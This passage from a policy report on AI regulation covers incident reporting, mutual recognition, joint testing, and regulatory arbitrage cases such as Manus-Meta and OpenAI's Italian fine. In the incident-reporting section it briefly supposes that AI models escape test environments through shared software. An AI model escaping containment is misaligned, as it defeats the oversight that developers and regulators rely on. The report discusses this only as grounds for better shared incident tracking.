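The easiest remedy is a common reporting form. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models, and it says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance may matter more than the form itself, because a company that fears blame has a reason to report late or not at all.

Christoph proposes that the AI Office also publish a classification of incidents by the end of 2026, aligned with the OECD's reporting framework. The Commission has accepted the general idea in its draft guidance on high-risk systems, which seeks alignment with the OECD wherever possible. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that this guidance does not cover the separate duty to report incidents involving the most capable models. The incidents that caused such alarm in 2026 fall under that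 duty.

With a shared classification, regulators could count similar accidents across developers and countries. Christoph wants them to use the results in testing, as aviation and drug regulators do. If five developers reported that models had escaped from test environments through the same kind of software, evaluators everywhere could start checking that software.

#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has complied. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. An American inspector normally need not visit a plant in Belgium that Belgian inspectors have approved, although the US may still inspect it. American officials first spent about two years assessing each EU country's regulator, and the agreement did not cover all of them for human medicines until 2019.

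Frontier AI is not ready for mutual recognition, because methods for testing models change from year to year, whereas drug inspectors on both sides check against similar manufacturing standards. Neither Britain nor the US government has a statutory approval of frontier models that the EU could recognise.

Christoph therefore suggests a more modest step, extending the common format he wants from the AI Office to other countries. Regulators would agree on the "minimum contents" of an evaluation report, and each would decide for itself whether the results were good enough. Singapore, for example, might accept a developer's evidence on biological weapons but use its own testers to examine how the model behaves in Malay or Tamil, which the European evaluators had left out.

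A common reporting form lets several regulators make independent judgements without repeating tests, but they all rely on the same evidence. If the developer's test missed a dangerous ability, even a well-designed form will pass that mistake on to regulators in ten countries. Foreign aviation authorities had this problem with the 737 MAX because they had largely relied on the American certification. They avoided further harm because each had kept the power to ground the aircraft.

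Under a sensible rule, countries would share documents freely, repeat a few of the most important tests, and each keep the power to act in an emergency. Christoph's proposal would allow this because it does not require countries to adopt the same safety standards.

#### Joint testing

Governments can also pool their evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. In 2024, several of its institutes tested the same Llama model and found that small differences in method could change the results. That year the American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

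Joint testing helps with the shortage of experts and gives regulators evidence that does not come from the developer, but most of the institutes depend on developers to give them access. The EU is an exception because rules in force since 10 August set out how the Commission obtains technical access to a model and selects independent experts for an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission could use that power to arrange access and appoint people with experience from other countries' institutes, subject to its confidentiality rules.

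Christoph wants a simple accreditation for these evaluators that new evaluators could complete within six months. Britain, which is coordinating the network in 2026, has promised to publish best-practice guidance that year.

### The EU's global pact and Britain's Manchester Compact

The EU wants more than shared forms and is trying again to negotiate a global AI agreement. It had failed to persuade President Trump, but the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, though she expects this to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders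 and are likely to happen again, Uuk reports.

Congress can write American law and hold hearings, but the president negotiates for the United States. A friendlier Congress may therefore bring domestic rules closer to Europe's before there is a treaty.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a separate proposal for a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for it during its G20 presidency in 2027, which would bring both the United States and China into the talks.

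Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support it.

In early December these were all still proposals. How useful the Manchester Compact is will depend on its details. A promise to disclose incidents could bring more reports to more governments, but regulators would still depend on what companies noticed and chose to admit. Independent checks could give regulators another source of information, provided the checkers had a right to enter without the developer's invitation.

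## Regulatory arbitrage by AI developers

A developer regulated by several governments can partly choose which ones. It can keep its headquarters in one country, train a model in another and release it first in a third. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that weaker rules apply, without a matching reduction in risk. If a developer moves a training run abroad to avoid a safety test and then sells the untested model to the same customers, those customers still face any danger the test would have found.

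Regulatory arbitrage is normally legal, unlike evasion, in which a company breaks a rule that applies to it, for example by smuggling chips or lying to an inspector. A company that moves for ordinary business reasons, such as cheap electricity, is not practicing arbitrage, even if the new location has lighter rules.

Withdrawing a product from a jurisdiction is arbitrage only to the extent that its risks remain there. Nachez, in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact*, calls Meta's decision to keep its multimodal Llama models out of Europe "geographic avoidance". That term is more accurate than "arbitrage", at least for the Europeans who really went without the models.

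Motive is the hardest part of regulatory arbitrage to establish. One test is whether a company would have moved if both places had the same rules. Outsiders can seldom tell, because a country with lighter rules may also have lower taxes or a government willing to invest.

### Race to the bottom or California effect

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that American states were competing for company registrations by weakening the protection of shareholders, and that Delaware was winning. The same argument applies to AI if governments relax their rules to attract laboratories and data centres, and others follow so as not to lose theirs. This is a race to the bottom. It needs three conditions:

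- Moving costs less than the company saves by escaping the rules.
- The company can still serve its old customers after it moves.
- The government that relaxes its rules gains jobs or revenue, while much of the harm falls elsewhere.

Company registration meets the first two conditions almost perfectly, since a business can incorporate in Delaware without moving its offices. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco.

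The opposite tendency is the California effect, which Bradford extended to the EU. The political scientist David Vogel described it in *Trading Up* (1995), using the example of California's limits on car exhaust, which were stricter than the rest of the country's. Congress raised the national standards to match in 1990. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America had reason to support stricter rules in Europe, because some of their competitors there did not yet meet them.

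Standards rise this way under much the same conditions that Bradford describes, above all a large market and a rule that applies to the product rather than the factory. It also helps if companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same.

Both theories can be right about the same developer, because the outcome depends on what each rule applies to. Moving its offices does not exempt a developer from a rule that covers every model sold in the EU, as long as it keeps selling there. But it can escape a rule that covers only training in a particular country by training elsewhere, without losing any customers.

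### What a developer can move

| What the developer moves or chooses | Rules it may avoid | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Some home-country laws, such as limits on who may invest | Rules of every market where it sells; its first home may still claim its technology |
| Legal establishment in the EU | Enforcement by a particular data protection authority | The GDPR itself, and the AI Act |
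| Training site | Local copyright and data-centre law | The AI Act's copyright duty; US conditions on advanced chips |
| Place of first release | A strict market's rules, for a time | All of those rules once the model arrives there |
| Hosting | Local powers to search or seize servers | The GDPR and the AI Act, if the service has EU users |
| Internal use instead of release | Possibly the AI Act's duties for models | California's law on internal use; criminal law on hacking |

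Most rules for frontier models apply wherever the product is offered, so moving offices or servers does little to help a developer avoid them. Delaying a release or keeping a model internal helps more.

Headquarters are also hard to move. A laboratory would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, and the government of the country it was leaving could stop it from taking its models, for example with an export order like the one Anthropic received.

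### Manus, from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect developed its early version, according to press reports cited in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and stopped serving users in China.

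The move was partly a response to American law. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), it allowed the parent company to reincorporate in Singapore and get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal under several laws, including those on technology exports and data transfers. On 27 April the office in China's state planning commission that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

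The buyer was American and the seller was registered in Singapore, so China needed a reason to treat the sale as its business. Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning in three steps:

1. The early research took place in Beijing, which gave China a territorial connection.
2. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in the country made "directly or indirectly", so a purchase abroad could count.
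3. The order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a company. The office could therefore treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.

This is an inference, because the order is a single sentence and gives no reasons. The companies could not appeal against it. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), Beijing chose its security review rules over other laws because controls on technology exports and data cannot reverse a change of ownership, and a merger review would have taken longer and required published reasons. The security review rules had been in force since 2021, but China had never before used them to undo a completed deal.

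Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026)). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete the data that certain users had generated since the acquisition (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). By September the founders were back in control and the company was still based in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

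凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Tencent and two Chinese investment firms would buy Meta's stake in Manus for roughly what Meta had paid, making Tencent the largest shareholder. A source quoted in 杨's *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (2026) said that regulators had led the change and that Tencent would still hold only a minority stake.

Relocation freed Manus from only some Chinese rules. China's measures on generative AI no longer covered it once it stopped serving the public there. It could keep working from Singapore, but it could not sell itself to an American company. Chinese authorities also kept some influence over the people involved. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that two executives had been advised not to leave China, although the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of this.

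Beijing announced new rules on outbound investment less than two months after the order, and they took effect on 1 July (Lim and Loo, 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*). The rules introduce supervision of the entire overseas investment process. China Money Network's *China’s New Outbound Investment Regulations and Their Impact on Singapore* (2026) reports that companies now have to consider where their staff work and where they develop their technology, as well as where they register. One lawyer expected a temporary slowdown in AI and robotics, while a Chinese entrepreneur in Singapore said founders still saw the city as a good base.

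China's state broadcaster said the Manus order prohibited "bath-style" expansion abroad, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins before a sale. A Chinese developer that opens a foreign office but keeps its Chinese owners seems to have less to fear.

### OpenAI's Irish company and the Italian fine

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company's lead regulator is the data protection authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment, so a company chooses its lead regulator when it chooses where to set up. A company without an EU establishment has no lead regulator, and each national authority can act against it.

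OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but its position later changed, according to the dates in a judgment by Rome's court of first instance (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A data breach affects ChatGPT |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI creates a subsidiary in Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority temporarily bans OpenAI from processing Italians' data |
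| 26 January 2024 | The Italian authority opens penalty proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority formally recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Italian authority fines OpenAI 15 million euros |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the fine |

The court annulled the fine on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that Italy no longer had the power to impose it, and therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

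The Italian authority had sent Ireland the alleged violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024, such as the failure to report the data breach. It argued that Ireland's later role could not affect conduct that was already over.

The court found no legal basis for this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country before a case is finally decided, the case moves to that country's authority. The opinion describes the problem as "mainly" one of continuing breaches, but the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge added that an authority's competence should not depend on first deciding what kind of breach had occurred.

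*Establish, Then Escape?*, an academic commentary, objects that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, and doubts that it could. If Ireland cannot, no authority can now act on those breaches, and the result is an "enforcement vacuum" rather than a transfer of jurisdiction.

The commentary applies the court's reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an establishment there and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case over conduct that had already ended could collapse.

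The judge's reading of the 2019 opinion on when competence becomes fixed is reasonable, since the opinion refers to any pending case. The objection about Ireland's powers is stronger, because moving a case protects nobody if the new authority cannot decide it. One national court's view does not settle the matter for the EU, and the commentary suggests that the Court of Justice may have to. Italy's fine, which no longer stands, was the only final decision by any European authority on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

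It is less clear that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape Italy's regulator. It created the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and the GDPR is the same law in both countries. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that Meta, Google, Apple and others went to Dublin for its corporate tax, which made the Irish authority their lead regulator. The incentive to choose a regulator exists whatever OpenAI intended, and the judgment has strengthened it for any company now under investigation.

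The AI Act leaves frontier developers little room to choose their regulator by choosing where in the EU to locate. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models throughout the EU, so a developer has the same regulator whether it opens an office in Dublin or Athens.

### Why training moves

A developer can train a model almost anywhere that has enough advanced chips and electricity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. The United Arab Emirates could offer capital, energy and land, all scarce where American developers usually build.

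Lighter AI rules would give an American developer little reason to go there. No federal statute regulates the training of frontier models, and California's law applies to the developer wherever its servers are. The chips also need American export approval, so the US government keeps considerable control over what happens at the site.

Developers can probably save more by choosing a training site with cheaper computing than one with looser rules. In an invented example, a training run costs 500 million dollars, and strict rules add 10 million for tests and documentation. A site that makes the run a tenth cheaper saves 50 million, five times as much as escaping the rules. A rule would have to be very expensive to outweigh even a modest difference in the price of computing. Copyright could be an exception if one country banned training on material that another allowed, because the developer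 would then gain data as well as save money.

South-East Asia provides better evidence that computing moved for legal reasons. US export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies could rent them remotely in countries such as Malaysia. This was arbitrage from Washington's point of view, because the controls were meant to limit China's AI capabilities, which depended little on where the servers were.

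The November 2026 US rule on chips for foreign data centres closed much of this gap. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. If it does, much of the demand must have come from customers who could not legally get the same chips at home. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

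### How often AI companies relocate because of regulation

The evidence that AI developers relocate because of regulation is limited and consists mostly of individual cases like Manus. A case can show that a move was possible and what happened next, but not how common such moves are. GovAI's count of delayed models is systematic, but it measures where companies released products, not where they put their offices or servers.

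*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that new arrivals fell by half afterwards. The apps that left disappeared, however, rather than moving to another country. Many were also small products with little revenue, whereas a frontier developer can spread compliance costs over a very large business.

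Companies' threats to leave a jurisdiction are poor evidence that they will. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their headquarters in California since the state adopted one of the strictest frontier AI laws in the United States.

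A proper study of regulatory arbitrage would follow similar companies before and after a new rule, some covered by it and some not, and record where each put its headquarters, staff and computing. It would also need to separate the rule's effects from those of changes in tax, visas and energy prices. Even a careful study might not find a clear pattern, because there are so few frontier developers.

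### How users choose their own rules

Customers can also buy through units based abroad. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales exposed a gap in American export controls. Anthropic, by contrast, has refused since September 2025 to serve companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are based.

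Open weights give users more choice. If a regulator makes a developer tighten its model's safeguards against hacking, users of the developer's website get the new safeguards at once, but someone who downloaded the weights can keep the old version or run it in another country. A user can also choose an open model from a developer outside the regulator's reach.

Rules on users are harder to escape. A bank in Milan that runs a downloaded model on servers in Dubai is still a deployer under the AI Act, because the bank is in Italy. Regulators can inspect a bank, but they will rarely know what an individual runs on a private computer.

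*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer restricting a dangerous model while people look for substitutes. A group that finds adequate substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year will have one after t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The rates for independent routes, such as theft, distillation and foreign releases, are added together.

Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers, or an average wait of 1.05 years. For illustration, foreign open-weight releases could contribute 0.65 to that total and all other routes 0.30.

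| | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without foreign open releases | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 26% |
| With them | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% |

In this example, one country's restriction loses more than two-thirds of its delaying effect because developers elsewhere publish comparable models. The rates are assumptions, and the delay matters most for attackers with the skill to find and adapt a substitute. Commey points out that less capable people have few ways to do this, so a restriction can still stop many of them. Defenders also wait, for an average of 1.43 years at Commey's assumed rate of 0.70, which is longer than the attackers wait.

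### Countermeasures

A government can make relocation pointless by applying its law to companies that affect its market, wherever they are based. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, although the US authorities had largely been willing to allow it. The Commission's jurisdiction depended on the companies' sales, including whether each had more than 250 million euros of turnover in the European Community, and not on where they were registered. An earlier judgment had also required a "foreseeable, immediate, and substantial" effect in the Community. An AI law with a similar test would cover a developer that moved to Singapore but kept its European customers, though the regulator would still need a way to collect a fine.

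A drawback of effects tests is that one government can end up deciding for others. General Electric and Honeywell abandoned their merger everywhere because one authority had refused it. If ten governments each claim a similar power over a model, the strictest may decide for all of them, even where it is wrong.

Duties attached to market access are easier to enforce, because the government can close its market to a company that refuses. ByteDance, the Chinese-founded owner of TikTok, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but a 2024 US law still required it to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. A new joint venture, in which ByteDance holds less than 20 per cent, took over that business in early 2026. The AI Act's copyright duty is also attached to market access.

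EU legislators could fix the problem in the Rome case with a narrower change: letting an authority that has opened a case keep it, at least for conduct that ended before the company had an establishment in the EU. A developer could still choose its lead regulator for future conduct, but it could no longer use that choice to end an investigation into past conduct.

Shared minimum standards give developers less reason to move, because the next country would require the same tests. An agreement among the main markets and the countries that control advanced chips would cover most developers that want customers and computing power, so not every country has to take part. However, governments might settle on a weak standard to get everyone to sign, then treat it as the most they may ask for. Open-weight models would also have to be tested before release, because no government can recall the copies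 afterwards.
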